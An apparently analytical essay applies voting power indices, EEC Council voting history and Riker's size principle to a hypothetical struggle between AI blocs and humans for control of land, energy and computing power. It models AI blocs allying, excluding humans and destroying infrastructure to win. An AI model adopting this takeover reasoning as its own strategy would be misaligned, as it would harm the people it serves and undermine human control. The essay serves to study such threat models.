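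The Shapley–Shubik index also treats all orders of joining as equally likely. Napel suggests why the order could matter: the most enthusiastic players might join first, so that the pivotal player is the least enthusiastic of those the coalition needs and the one to whom it must concede most. If so, human power in the two-bloc example depends on timing. Humans would not be pivotal if they rushed to a protector out of fear and joined first, or if they waited until A and B had made a deal and joined last. They would decide the result only if they joined when exactly one bloc had committed itself. An index of 1/3 averages these cases without using any information about how humans behave.

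Shapley and Shubik called the scheme of orders "just a convenient conceptual device", as Felsenthal and Machover (2000) point out in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, and did not mean it as a theory of how coalitions form. A better defence of the index is Shapley's proof that any other way of dividing power would conflict with one of a few conditions, such as equal power for players in equal positions. But people can reject those conditions, and reading the index as a probability raises a further difficulty. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) argues that, on this reading, the index already assumes something about how players' choices are related, and so does not measure the effect of the rules alone.

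The Penrose–Banzhaf index avoids that assumption by modelling each player's choice as an independent coin flip. Gelman and colleagues tested this model against American and European elections and rejected it. Under the model, the chance that one vote decides an election would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. In the data, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters itself. Their evidence comes from large electorates and does not show how a handful of blocs would behave. Still, AI blocs that faced the same shortage or feared the same rival would be unlikely to choose their allies independently.

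Some evidence points the other way. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people with blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms, which removed most other political influences. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while their vote shares did not. This supports the basic claim that weight and power differ, at least when little besides votes is at stake, but a conflict between AI blocs would involve much more than votes.

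### Influence over the result or a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover think that much of the confusion about power indices comes from mixing up two notions of power. *I-power* is a player's influence over the outcome. *P-power* is the share a player can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. In their view, the Penrose–Banzhaf index measures I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index is an attempt to measure P-power.

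Both notions could matter to humans. Suppose A would leave people alone after winning and B would not. Humans would then benefit from A's victory whether or not they had joined its coalition, so I-power would be the relevant notion. If the winners instead divided land, energy and computing power among themselves, humans outside the coalition would get nothing, so P-power would matter more.

The difference shows up when the threshold changes. Felsenthal and Machover compare three equal voters under a simple majority and under unanimity. Each voter's share of the prize should be 1/3 either way, but the Penrose–Banzhaf index falls from 1/2 to 1/4 because unanimity makes it harder for anyone to get a proposal passed. In the three-bloc example, raising the threshold from two thirds to unanimity leaves the human Shapley–Shubik index at 1/4 but cuts the Penrose–Banzhaf index from 3/8 to 1/8. The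 Shapley–Shubik index cannot reflect a loss shared by all players because their power always adds up to one, as Riker notes.

Felsenthal and Machover also describe a refinement by the sociologist James Coleman, who separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. For humans, the power to prevent is the fraction of winning coalitions that would lose without them. The power to initiate is the fraction of losing sets that would win if humans joined. Under unanimity in the three-bloc example, humans can prevent any victory, so their power to prevent is 1, but they can turn only one of the 15 losing sets into a winner, so their power to initiate is 1/15. At two thirds, their power to prevent is 3/5 and their power to initiate is 3/11. Humans would prefer unanimity if they mainly wanted to stop any bloc from dominating, and two thirds if they needed a coalition to do something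 for them.

Unlike I-power, P-power also requires that the players be able to make binding agreements about how to divide the prize, and whether humans and AI blocs could do so is disputed. An index of 1/3 therefore does not guarantee a third of the winnings, and how much a small pivotal partner would receive needs separate study. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can give P-power a consistent mathematical form, because there is no convincing general theory of bargaining among more than two players. They also cite a study of large companies in which the Penrose–Banzhaf index matched expert judgements of the biggest shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

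Napel is less ready to discard either index. He recommends Penrose–Banzhaf when players vote on a fixed proposal made by an outsider, and Shapley–Shubik when the players' preferences vary along a scale and influence the proposal. AI blocs that negotiated their own alliances would be closer to the second case.

### What the rules alone confer

Defenders mainly reply that the indices are meant to leave preferences out. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish *a priori* power, which comes from the decision rule alone, from actual power, which also depends on diplomacy, interests and alliances. They compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. They accept that a priori power is a poor measure of the power known players have over a known issue.

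They use a priori power mainly to design constitutions, where tailoring the rules to passing alliances would be a mistake. That defence helps little here, because nobody is designing a voting rule for AI blocs, and the "rule" is an estimate of who could defeat whom. Two other uses they mention apply better. A priori power provides a baseline for judging how much actual alliances add to or take away from a player's power. It is also a reasonable long-run estimate when nobody can predict the players' preferences, and the preferences of future AI blocs are about as hard to predict as any.

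Better information, when available, can replace the assumption of ignorance. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) connects the two kinds of power by counting the outcomes a player can choose between. In a yes-or-no decision, that number is two for a decisive player and one for any other. The usual indices follow from its average, given some assumption about what the other players prefer. In the two-bloc example, humans are decisive whenever A and B are on opposite sides, which happens half the time if the blocs' votes are independent coin flips. If good evidence showed that A and B would oppose each other in nine contests out of ten, humans would be decisive in nine out of ten.

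A positive index is an average over cases, so preferences can make a player's actual power much higher or lower. But a player with an index of 0, called a null player, changes no result in any order of joining, whatever the others want. Luxembourg was a null player in the first Council of the European Economic Community, although it had a vote. If humans were null players in the three-bloc example, they could gain power only if the players, the weights or the threshold changed.

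## When a positive share carries no power: Luxembourg in the EEC Council

The European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six member states. Their governments took its main decisions in the Council of Ministers. For decisions by qualified majority, the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave Germany, France and Italy 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the European Commission, the EEC's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes.

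Luxembourg could have changed the result only if the supporters among the other five states had exactly 11 votes. Each of those five states had an even number of votes, so any group of them did too. If the supporters had 10 votes, the proposal failed even with Luxembourg's vote, and if they had 12, it passed without it. Luxembourg therefore had a power index of 0, even though it held 5.9 percent of the votes, slightly more than the human share in the three-bloc example.

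The threshold mattered as much as the weights. If proposals had needed 13 votes, Luxembourg would have been decisive whenever the other countries in favor had exactly 12. They could reach 12 in four ways, with all three large countries or with any two of them plus Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index would then have been 7/60, or about 11.7 percent.

Luxembourg was also a null player in votes on the European Social Fund budget, even though the other members' weights were not all even. The treaty used a separate scale for this budget, with 32 votes each for Germany and France, 20 for Italy, 8 for Belgium, 7 for the Netherlands and 1 for Luxembourg. The threshold was 67, so Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other members in favour had exactly 66 votes. No combination of their votes adds up to 66, and the closest totals are 64 and 67.

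### A second condition for winning

Textbooks often cite Luxembourg as the standard real-world null player. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, objects that this is true only of decisions on a Commission proposal. Other qualified-majority decisions, such as setting judges' salaries, required 12 votes from at least four states. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth state, so adding Luxembourg let them pass a decision. Luxembourg's vote changed the result in no other case, which gives it an index of 3! × 2! / 6!, or 1/60.

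A similar condition would do more for humans. If a coalition in the three-bloc example needed at least three of the four players as well as more than 50 points, A and B, which have 62 points together, would also need either C or humans to win. The human index would rise from 0 to 1/4, the same as each bloc's.

A rule like the four-state condition would be hard to enforce among AI blocs. Luxembourg could rely on the condition because all six states accepted the treaty's voting rules. If a state broke the treaty, the Commission or another member could take it to the Court of Justice, whose judgment it had to obey. The AI blocs would have no such court above them. If A and B promised to seek a third player's consent and then ignored the promise, they would still have 62 points. The condition would bind them only if breaking it stopped them from winning, for example because humans could withhold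 an input that no bloc could replace.

The treaty also limited what Luxembourg could lose. A government that lost a Council vote might have to accept a rule it disliked, but it kept its territory and its seat. Humans without power in a contest for control of the world would have no such guarantee.

### A joint bloc

Luxembourg had formed an economic union with Belgium in 1922, and in 1958 the two countries and the Netherlands signed a treaty creating the Benelux economic union. Mayer therefore treats the three as one player with 5 votes, and assumes that any two of them decide how all 5 are cast. Luxembourg is then decisive when two of the three large countries support a proposal and Belgium and the Netherlands disagree. There are six such cases, which give Luxembourg an index of 0.10.

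This gain comes from its partners' shares, at least on the Shapley–Shubik index. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) puts Belgium and the Netherlands at 15 percent each when all six states vote separately. In Mayer's joint bloc, the three members have 10 percent each, so their total is still 30 percent and the large countries lose nothing. Luxembourg's vote also did not make the bloc stronger. A bloc of only Belgium and the Netherlands, with 4 votes, would have needed two large countries to win, just as the bloc of 5 did.

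Mayer's bloc looks more favourable under the Penrose–Banzhaf index. Belgium and the Netherlands each have 3/16 whether they vote separately or in the bloc, while Luxembourg goes from 0 to 3/16. Luxembourg's partners would have had a reason to leave it out if the three were dividing a fixed prize, but they lost nothing by including it if they cared about influence over decisions.

In the three-bloc example, A and B could form a union with humans in which any two of the three decide. The union would have 67 points and could always defeat C. Humans would settle every disagreement between A and B, and their Shapley–Shubik index would be 1/3. The two blocs might accept this to avoid deadlock, but they would have to give humans an equal vote despite the difference in weight. If votes in the union followed weight, B would have 32 points against 35 for A and humans together. B would therefore still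 need an ally, and humans would still matter, but they would not if the gap between A and B were large enough.

Such a union would also have to hold together when one side lost an internal vote. If humans sided with A, B would have to put its 32 points behind a decision it opposed. It could instead leave and join C, for a combined 65 points. The Benelux countries had common institutions and decades of cooperation to discourage such a split, but even for them, Mayer assumes that they would vote together and does not test this against voting records.

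### A go-between

Luxembourg's best-known contribution in these years had little to do with its vote. The EEC was due to extend majority voting in January 1966, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected. He feared, among other things, that the other states would outvote France on farm policy. Together they had 13 votes, one more than they needed. Danescu (2013), in *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, describes how France boycotted the Council for six months from July 1965 and prevented the EEC from operating. France then agreed to negotiate because it was worried about isolation and the effect on its economy.

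Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks because Luxembourg held the Council presidency, which rotated every six months. His delegation drafted a working document and revised it as the discussion progressed. Danescu considers Werner's contribution decisive, although some of the details come from Werner's own memoirs.

The agreement became known as the Luxembourg Compromise. When a majority vote would affect a state's very important interests, the Council would try to find a solution everyone could accept. France insisted that discussion must then continue until all six agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement. In practice, governments came to treat the agreement as giving each of them a veto, sometimes over minor issues.

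This informal veto shaped the Council's work until the mid-1980s without depending on legal force. A British minister told Parliament in 1982 that the compromise "is not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982). Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) report that the Council adopted 40 legislative proposals by qualified majority in 1986, three times as many as in 1985.

If all six states have a veto, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/6. Mayer notes that every state also had a veto during a transition period that ended in December 1965. The rule that made Luxembourg a null player therefore had much less effect between 1958 and 1972 than its prominence in textbooks suggests. Antonakakis and colleagues still give Luxembourg an index of 0 for those years because their calculations omit the informal veto.

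Luxembourg owed its new veto largely to France, which had demanded one for itself and could paralyse the EEC by staying away. Humans might benefit in the same way. If each AI bloc feared that the other two would combine against it, all three might agree not to take major decisions over any player's objection. But they would have to count humans as a player, and a veto for A, B and C alone would protect the blocs just as well.

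Mediation can also matter without a veto. Mayer measures it with the *position value*, which gives credit for connecting players. Pairs of players form links in random order until one completes a connected group with enough votes to win. The two players joined by that link share the credit equally, and a player's position value is its average credit over all orders.

For example, France might already be linked to Germany and Belgium, giving the three 10 votes, while the Netherlands is linked only to Luxembourg. When Luxembourg then links to France, the connected group has 13 votes, and Luxembourg gets half the credit, even though the group needed the Dutch votes and not Luxembourg's. When links are possible between all six states, Luxembourg's position value is about 0.10.

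Humans in the three-bloc example have a position value of exactly 1/10. Half the time, the first link joins two blocs, which can then win without humans. Otherwise, it joins humans to one bloc, and any second link then connects two blocs and wins. Two of the five possible second links involve humans. The winning link therefore includes humans with probability 1/2 × 2/5, or 1/5, and they receive half the credit for it.

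Little can be concluded from either figure. Mayer points out that when everyone can talk to everyone else, a null player always has a positive position value unless one player can win alone. The calculation also assumes that links form at random. Humans would contribute nothing if A and B contacted each other first, but the human value would be 1/2 if the blocs could communicate only through humans. Humans would be useful mediators only if they offered something that direct talks lacked, such as a reputation for carrying messages honestly. Their small weight might help, since neither side would have much to fear from them.

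A null player can also gain from the right to make proposals. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) applies a standard bargaining model to the Council, in which each state has an equal chance of proposing how to divide a fixed budget. Under the 1958 rules, Luxembourg can expect 1/21 of the budget, or 4.8 percent. It has a one-in-six chance of being the proposer, in which case it has to offer 15/21 to other states for their votes and keeps 6/21. It gets nothing when another state proposes. The same right would help humans only if the blocs gave them a turn to propose and would rather accept a reasonable offer than wait for the next one.

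### A new entrant

When the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined the EEC in 1973, the Council's voting weights changed. The amended article in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community* gives 10 votes each to the four large countries, 5 each to Belgium and the Netherlands, 3 each to Denmark and Ireland, and 2 to Luxembourg. Decisions on a Commission proposal needed 41 of the 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but its power index rose above zero. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, use the term *paradox of new members* for cases where adding members to a voting body increases an existing member's power.

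Luxembourg was now decisive whenever the other supporters had 39 or 40 votes. No combination gives 39, but five give 40: the four large countries together, or any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. With nine members, the set of four adds 4! × 4! / 9!, or 1/630, to Luxembourg's index. Each of the four sets of five adds 5! × 3! / 9!, or 1/504. The total is 1/105, or 0.95 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues give the same figure and also calculate the index after later enlargements.

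| From | Luxembourg's votes | Total votes | Threshold | Luxembourg's share of votes | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 | 17 | 12 | 5.9% | 0 |
| 1973 | 2 | 58 | 41 | 3.4% | 0.95% |
| 1981 | 2 | 63 | 45 | 3.2% | 3.02% |
| 1986 | 2 | 76 | 54 | 2.6% | 1.18% |
| 1995 | 2 | 87 | 62 | 2.3% | 2.07% |

Luxembourg kept 2 votes from 1973 onwards, but its power index roughly tripled when Greece joined in 1981 and fell by more than half when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. Felsenthal and Machover attribute its gains mostly to "blunders in allocating weights". In the bargaining model, Luxembourg's expected share also rises in 1973, from 4.8 to 6.3 percent, but it falls to 4 percent in 1981, whereas the index rises.

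Drouvelis and colleagues also tested the paradox in a laboratory experiment in which 160 people bargained in small groups over 120 points. In one version, three players had 3, 2 and 2 votes and needed 5 to pass a proposal, so the player with 3 votes had a veto. In another, a fourth player with 1 vote joined, so the two weaker players could win with the newcomer. Their average earnings rose from about 25 points each to 30, although four people were now sharing the 120 points. This is good evidence that an entrant can strengthen an existing player by giving it another possible partner. But nobody in the original group was a null player, so the experiment did not test whether a player's power can rise from zero.

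A new bloc could raise the human index above zero in the three-bloc example. If bloc D joined with 30 points of new resources, the total would be 130, and a coalition would need more than 65. No two blocs could then win alone, since even the largest pair, B and C, has only 65. Every pair except A and D could win with human help. The human share would fall from 5 to 3.8 percent, but the human index would rise from 0 to 1/6, the same as A's and D's. But if D had 20 or 60 points instead, humans would remain a null player.

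Existing members do not always have a reason to resist a newcomer. *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers* (Montero 2010) finds that a majority of EEC members would have favoured the 1981 enlargement even if they had been bargaining over a fixed budget. But if D arrived with 30 points, A's index would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and B's and C's from 1/3 to 1/4. All three would have a reason to stop D from forming, and any two would be strong enough to try without asking humans.

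## Predicting which coalition forms: Riker's size principle

In the two-bloc example, any two of A, B and humans can win, and the Shapley–Shubik index treats the three possible pairs alike. Predicting which pair will form requires a theory of what the players want. The best-known is the *size principle* of the political scientist William Riker, who argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that players build coalitions just large enough to win.

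The memoir *William Harrison Riker*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, gives four conditions for the size principle. The prize is fixed, so whatever one side gains the other loses (a *zero-sum* game). Coalition members can compensate one another with money, promises or favours (*side payments*). The players are rational, which for Riker meant that they want to win and choose the larger payoff. They have perfect information, so they know when they have enough support. Riker claimed that only minimum winning coalitions form under these conditions.

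The economist Anthony Downs had assumed that politicians want as many votes as they can get. In Riker's theory, politicians must also share resources with their supporters after they win, so each supporter beyond the number they need adds another claim on those resources.

### Why winners would drop a member

When the prize is fixed, winners can gain only what losers lose. A coalition of everybody gains nothing, because nobody is left to take from. Each player who switches from the losing side to the winning side leaves the winners with one fewer player to take from and one more to share the gains with. If a coalition can win without some member, the others do better by dropping that member, and they keep dropping members until the coalition needs every remaining member to win.

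To apply this to the two examples, suppose that the winners take a prize of 100 and divide it in proportion to their weights.

| Example | Coalition | Combined weight | Each member's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bloc | B and humans | 52 | B 90.4, humans 9.6 |
| Two-bloc | A and humans | 53 | A 90.6, humans 9.4 |
| Two-bloc | A and B | 95 | A 50.5, B 49.5 |
| Three-bloc | A and B | 62 | A 48.4, B 51.6 |
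| Three-bloc | A and C | 63 | A 47.6, C 52.4 |
| Three-bloc | B and C | 65 | B 49.2, C 50.8 |
| Three-bloc | A, B and humans | 67 | A 44.8, B 47.8, humans 7.5 |

In the two-bloc example, the minimum winning coalition is B with humans. B gets far more with humans than with A, and humans get slightly more with B than with A. A, the strongest player, gets nothing. In the three-bloc example, the minimum winning coalition is A with B, and each does better with the other than with C. They leave out both C, the strongest bloc, and humans. A and B would each lose almost 4 points by letting humans in, and they can already win without them.

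Humans prefer B to A by only 0.2 of a point. If A offered them 10 instead of 9.4, they would do better to join A. This comparison doesn't settle how much humans would actually receive, but it shows that the size principle is a better guide to whether humans join the winning coalition than to which bloc they join.

Riker worked out which coalitions are most valuable when three groups differ in size and any two can win. According to Damiani's (2026) history of Riker's theory, *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, the two smaller groups form the most valuable coalition, and the smallest group belongs to each of the top two. Humans are the smallest group in the two-bloc example.

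Riker illustrated the principle with the American presidential election that the House of Representatives decided in 1825. Each of the 24 states had one vote, so a candidate needed 13. In Riker's reconstruction, Andrew Jackson began with 11 states, John Quincy Adams with 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with 3 each. The House could consider only three candidates, so Clay had to support someone else. After some shifting, Adams had 9 states, Jackson 7, and Crawford and Clay 4 each. Adams and Clay then combined their states for exactly 13. Adams became president and Clay became secretary of state. The case fits the principle, but Adams, Clay and Crawford were all hostile to Jackson, and that hostility would explain the result about as well as the size principle does.

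### The dispute over the proof

Riker gave his argument mostly in words, and other political scientists soon questioned whether it held. In *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, Damiani follows the dispute through a game with five identical players, any three of whom can win together.

| Size of winning coalition | Winners' total | Equal share per winner | Equal share per loser |
|---|---|---|---|
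| 5 | 0 | 0 | No losers |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | −20 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | −15 |

Suppose four players have formed a coalition and have 5 each. Riker expected three of them to expel the fourth, which would give them 10 each. In 1971 Robert Butterworth pointed out that the fourth player would fall from 5 to −15 and would give up a good deal to prevent that. If it gives 6 to each of the others, they have 11 each and it has −13. All four are better off than they would be after an expulsion, so the larger coalition can survive.

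Butterworth proposed a weaker principle that limits how many players can gain but not how many can join the coalition. In this game at most three can gain, but a fourth may accept a loss to be let in. Humans could therefore belong to the winning coalition among AI blocs and still be worse off than before the contest, because they gave up resources to the other members to avoid a worse outcome.

Riker replied that if three players end up with 11 each, a coalition of three must be worth 33, but the rules make it worth 30. This is a weak answer because the extra 3 points come from the fourth player, and the four payoffs still add up to 20, as the rules require.

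Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1974 that neither man had said what would make an outcome stable. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's "stable set", the original definition for games with many players, allows stable outcomes with coalitions of three, four or five players, so it does not determine coalition size. Shepsle then tried a stricter test. A player may object to a division by proposing another coalition in which it would do better and its new partners would do at least as well. The division passes only if the player who would be abandoned can always make a counteroffer. The only divisions that passed gave 10 to each of three winners and −15 to each of two losers. Shepsle concluded that bargaining pushes coalitions towards the minimum size but does not keep them there.

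A player threatened with exclusion also has a better option than bribery. Shepsle's rejoinder to Butterworth, *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), notes that a player who stands to lose 20 can try to win over two of the winners and form a new coalition, again of three members. The player has 30 points to bargain with, the 20 it would otherwise lose plus the 10 it would gain by winning. It could offer the two winners 15 each and be no worse off than if it were excluded. In the two-bloc example, A has the same option if B and humans join forces, since A would otherwise get nothing and can outbid either of them.

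Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a proof in an unpublished 1975 paper. They assumed that every subgroup of a coalition must receive at least what it could get on its own, since otherwise it would leave. Butterworth's bribe violates this condition, because the fourth player and any two of the others have 9 points between them (11 + 11 − 13) but could get 30 as a coalition of three. No other division of the 20 points would work either. Four players contain four possible trios, and each trio must get at least 30, for a total of 120. But each player belongs to three of the trios, so the trios' totals add up to only three times 20, or 60.

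They then proved two general results. In games where a coalition either wins everything or wins nothing, a winning coalition that passes the test is either minimal or contains members who would do just as well by staying out. In games with identical players where an additional member adds less than the average share of existing members, every winning coalition that passes the test is minimal.

In the two-bloc example, the result for win-or-lose games rules out a coalition of all three players, because each pair inside it could demand the whole prize. In the three-bloc example, A and B might let humans join, but humans would get nothing, since A and B can take the whole prize without them. However, the proof shows only that coalitions will be minimal, meaning that they have no unnecessary members. All three pairs in the two-bloc example are minimal, so picking out B with humans as the *minimum*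 winning coalition, as Riker wanted, still requires assuming something like division by weight.

Hardin (1976) found in *Hollow Victory* that Riker's own argument works only for a very restricted class of games. When players are identical, it requires that losers cannot reduce their losses by joining together, so each loses as much as it would if everyone else combined against it. The five-player game breaks this condition because a lone loser loses 20 but two losers lose only 15 each. If two losers instead lost 20 each, a coalition of three would be worth 40. To stay in a coalition of four, which is worth only 20, the fourth member would have to leave the other three with 40. It would end up with −20, the same as if they threw it out, so bribery would be pointless and the smallest winning coalition would form.

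The size principle holds in two kinds of game. In one, the winners take a fixed prize and any group of them that could do better alone is free to leave. In the other, the losers gain nothing from joint resistance, so an unwanted member cannot offer the winners enough to be worth keeping. The two-bloc example meets Hardin's condition because a winning pair leaves only one loser. In the three-bloc example, humans and C might resist more effectively together than apart. Humans could then lose more by being left out than A and B would gain by excluding them, and might be able to offer A and B enough to be included.

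### Counts of cabinets

Parliaments provide the largest body of evidence on which coalitions form. Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, classified 698 cabinets that governed 20 countries between 1945 and 2021.

| Type of cabinet | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus coalition (more parties than it needs) | 31% | 216 |
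| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% | 199 |
| Single party with a majority | 16.5% | 115 |
| Single party without a majority | 13.4% | 94 |
| Several parties without a majority | 10.5% | 73 |

Surplus coalitions are slightly more common than minimal winning ones, and minority cabinets make up about 24 percent of the total, though both would be rare if Riker were right about parliaments. Thürk and Stecker's *Flexible, stable and effective?* puts the share of minority cabinets higher, at about a third of all governments. An earlier study of 17 countries that Improta cites found that 30.5 percent of cabinets were minimal winning coalitions, so the low share of these coalitions does not come from one unusual dataset.

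Countries differ widely from these averages. Almost 80 percent of cabinets in Austria and Germany were minimal winning coalitions, compared with none in Malta, Spain or Switzerland. Improta suggests that parties care about policy as well as office, or that they lack full information about one another.

These figures test the size principle leniently, because they count minimal coalitions rather than minimum ones. All three pairs in the two-bloc example would count as minimal under the definition in CPDS's *Codebook Government Composition 1960-2023* (2025), which accompanies a dataset on governments. But the percentages mean little without a baseline. In the three-bloc example, three of the eight winning coalitions are minimal, so a coalition chosen at random would be minimal 37.5 percent of the time. In a parliament with many small parties, that baseline could be far lower, and a share of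 28.5 percent might then reflect a real preference for small coalitions.

A further difficulty, which Riker accepted, is that players who are unsure of their support will recruit more partners than they need. This is one of several reasons for surplus members that the next section discusses. Damiani points out that it makes the principle hard to refute, because anyone can blame an oversized coalition on poor information. To get around this, Riker looked at cases in which leaders clearly knew they had too many supporters, and checked whether they tried to shed some. For example, when Jackson became president in 1829, almost everyone claimed to belong to his party, and he drove some of them out. But Riker chose these cases himself, so they illustrate the principle better than they test it. Hardin reports that votes in the House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the principle, and that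 more than a fifth of them were nearly unanimous.

### Alliances in civil wars

A struggle between AI blocs with no government above them would resemble a civil war more than a cabinet negotiation. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), Fotini Christia applies Riker's idea to wars with three or more sides. Each armed group wants an alliance strong enough to win but small enough that the group gets a large share of power. It also fears winning as the weaker partner, because nobody could stop a stronger ally from turning on it after the victory.

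Christia developed the theory from the wars in Afghanistan (1992–1998) and Bosnia (1992–1995). She tested it on earlier wars in both countries, on local commanders' choices in Afghanistan, and on a set of 53 civil wars with several sides and at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Alliances changed at least once in 45 of the 53 wars and at least three times in 27, with an average of about one change every three years. Christia concludes that relative power drives alliance choices, and that leaders find ethnic or religious reasons for an alliance after they have made it.

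Some reversals were very quick. According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, the Uzbek leader Abdul Malik Pahlawan agreed in May 1997 to share power with the Taliban, who marched into the city of Mazar-i-Sharif. He changed his mind two days later.

Christia expects more switching where power is evenly balanced, because a small gain or loss can then change which side is worth joining. The blocs in the two-bloc example are almost evenly balanced, so on this theory humans should expect any alliance they join to be short-lived. They would also gain less from switching than Afghan commanders did. With 5 points against 47 or 48, they would be much weaker than either partner, so switching could postpone the danger of betrayal but not remove it.

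Frequent switching does not prove that alliances settle at the minimum size. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of Christia's book, Costantino Pischedda says that in some of the case studies it is hard to tell whether an alliance was a minimum winning coalition. The theory seems to fail in Bosnia, where Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 and 1994 even though the Serbs were stronger than either and had grown stronger since the start of the war. Christia answers that the balance within each region mattered more then, and agrees that further research is needed on when regional balances matter more. Pischedda also lists rebel groups that fought one another while facing a far stronger government, as in Algeria, Angola and Sri Lanka. Christia replies that the theory concerns probabilities, and that switching is rarer in wars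 with one dominant side.

Pischedda's most important objection is that a barely sufficient alliance takes longer to win and is more likely to lose. Suppose, in the two-bloc example, that a coalition's chance of winning equals its share of all power, and the winners divide the prize by weight. B and humans then have a 52 percent chance of winning, and B would get 47/52 of the prize, so B can expect 47 percent on average. B can expect the same 47 percent with A as its partner (95 percent of 47/95) or alone, so nobody gains by keeping the coalition small. The size principle therefore holds only if a small majority is nearly certain to win, as it is in a parliament. Christia answers that groups weigh the harm of a longer war against the risk of being destroyed by a stronger ally, and that the second is often greater.

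A later study of rebel coalitions, *Who Joins and Who Fights?* (2020), partly supports the size principle. It finds that armed groups are more likely to cooperate informally when their joint strength is not too high and when they are about equally strong. In the three-bloc example, A and B meet both conditions better than any coalition that includes humans. In the two-bloc example, the conditions conflict. B and humans have a low joint strength but are very unequal, while A and B are almost equal but together hold 95 percent of all power.

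### Whether the prize would be fixed

Even early readers who admired Riker's book doubted its assumption of a fixed prize. In a review quoted by Damiani, Richard Fagen found that this zero-sum condition suited legislatures better than international politics. AI blocs with no common government would be closer to states than to parties, so his objection would apply to them. The game theorist Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript, thought that the condition fits only a limited period within a longer relationship, but that much of Riker's analysis would hold without it. Riker defended the condition by arguing that some players treat a contest as pure conflict even when it is not, and then behave as the theory predicts.

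AI blocs would be competing for a nearly fixed prize if the winners gained permanent control of a limited stock of land, energy and chips. The prize would be less fixed the longer the blocs expected to coexist, because they could trade, share discoveries and build more of what they wanted.

If a larger coalition can produce more, its members have a reason to let others in. In Riker's theory, a coalition's value can rise with its size up to a peak, and members want to expel others only beyond that peak. In the three-bloc example, A and B have 62 points. If the winners divide the prize by weight, bringing in humans with 5 points benefits A and B only if it enlarges the prize by more than 5/62, or about 8 percent. Bringing in C, with 33 points, would have to enlarge it by more than 53 percent. The gain required to include humans is small because their share is small, and it would be smaller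 still if they accepted less than their weight would give them. But they would have to add something that A and B could not produce or take for themselves, and Mohseni argued that this contribution shrinks to nothing as AIs learn to do without human work.

Fighting can also shrink the prize, which would hurt humans in the two-bloc example. Riker assumed that losers would rather accept a decision than leave the body that made it. A bloc facing destruction has no reason to accept defeat, and might wreck its data centres and power stations before it gave them up. If B and humans beat A, B gets 90.4 percent of whatever is left. If B shares the prize with A instead, and the two can push humans aside without destroying much, B gets 49.5 percent of the whole. B therefore does better with A if the war would destroy more than about 45 percent of the prize. The threshold for A is slightly lower, at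 about 44 percent. Above both thresholds, the blocs would rather settle with each other, and the coalition that the size principle ranks last, with 95 points, becomes the one to expect.

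## When coalitions take in partners they do not need

Nearly a third of the cabinets that Improta counted had at least one *surplus member*, a partner the coalition could have lost and still won. In the three-bloc example, humans could join a winning coalition only as surplus members, because any two blocs win without them. Whether two blocs would let humans in anyway depends on what coalitions gain from partners they do not need.

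### Insurance against a wrong estimate

Riker himself attributed surplus members to uncertainty about support. The three-bloc example can show how much an extra partner would be worth under that uncertainty.

Suppose A and B expect to have 62 points, but their estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8. They fall below the 50 points they need to win if the estimate is more than 12 points too high, which has a 6.7 percent chance of happening. With humans they expect 67 points, so the estimate would have to be more than 17 points too high, and the chance drops to 1.7 percent. Human help therefore raises their chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and A and B could give humans up to about 5 percent of the prize and be no worse off on average.

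That ceiling is below the 7.5 percent that humans would get if all three divided the prize by weight, so A and B would turn down a proportional deal. They would give humans a larger share if defeat also meant losing things they already had. If those possessions were worth as much as the prize, the ceiling would double to 10 percent.

C could protect A and B from more of the risk than humans could, since the three blocs together would have 95 points and almost no chance of falling short. But removing the whole risk is worth only 6.7 percent of the prize, and C, with a third of all power, is unlikely to accept so small a share. Humans would remove three quarters of the risk and could ask for less.

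The most that human help could be worth depends heavily on how uncertain A and B are about their own strength. With a standard deviation of 4 instead of 8, their chance of falling short would be only 0.1 percent, and human help would be worth no more than that. With a standard deviation of 12, it would be worth up to 8 percent. Humans would therefore lose if the blocs could measure their own strength better.

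Humans would also have to deliver what they promised. In the last three rows of this table, they contribute 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Human support | Chance that the alliance falls short | Most that humans could charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | Nothing |
| Always 5 points | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 5 points half the time, otherwise nothing | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Varies independently of the blocs' strength | 2.0% | 4.7% |
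| Rises and falls exactly with the blocs' strength | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Rises exactly when the blocs' strength falls | 0.2% | 6.5% |

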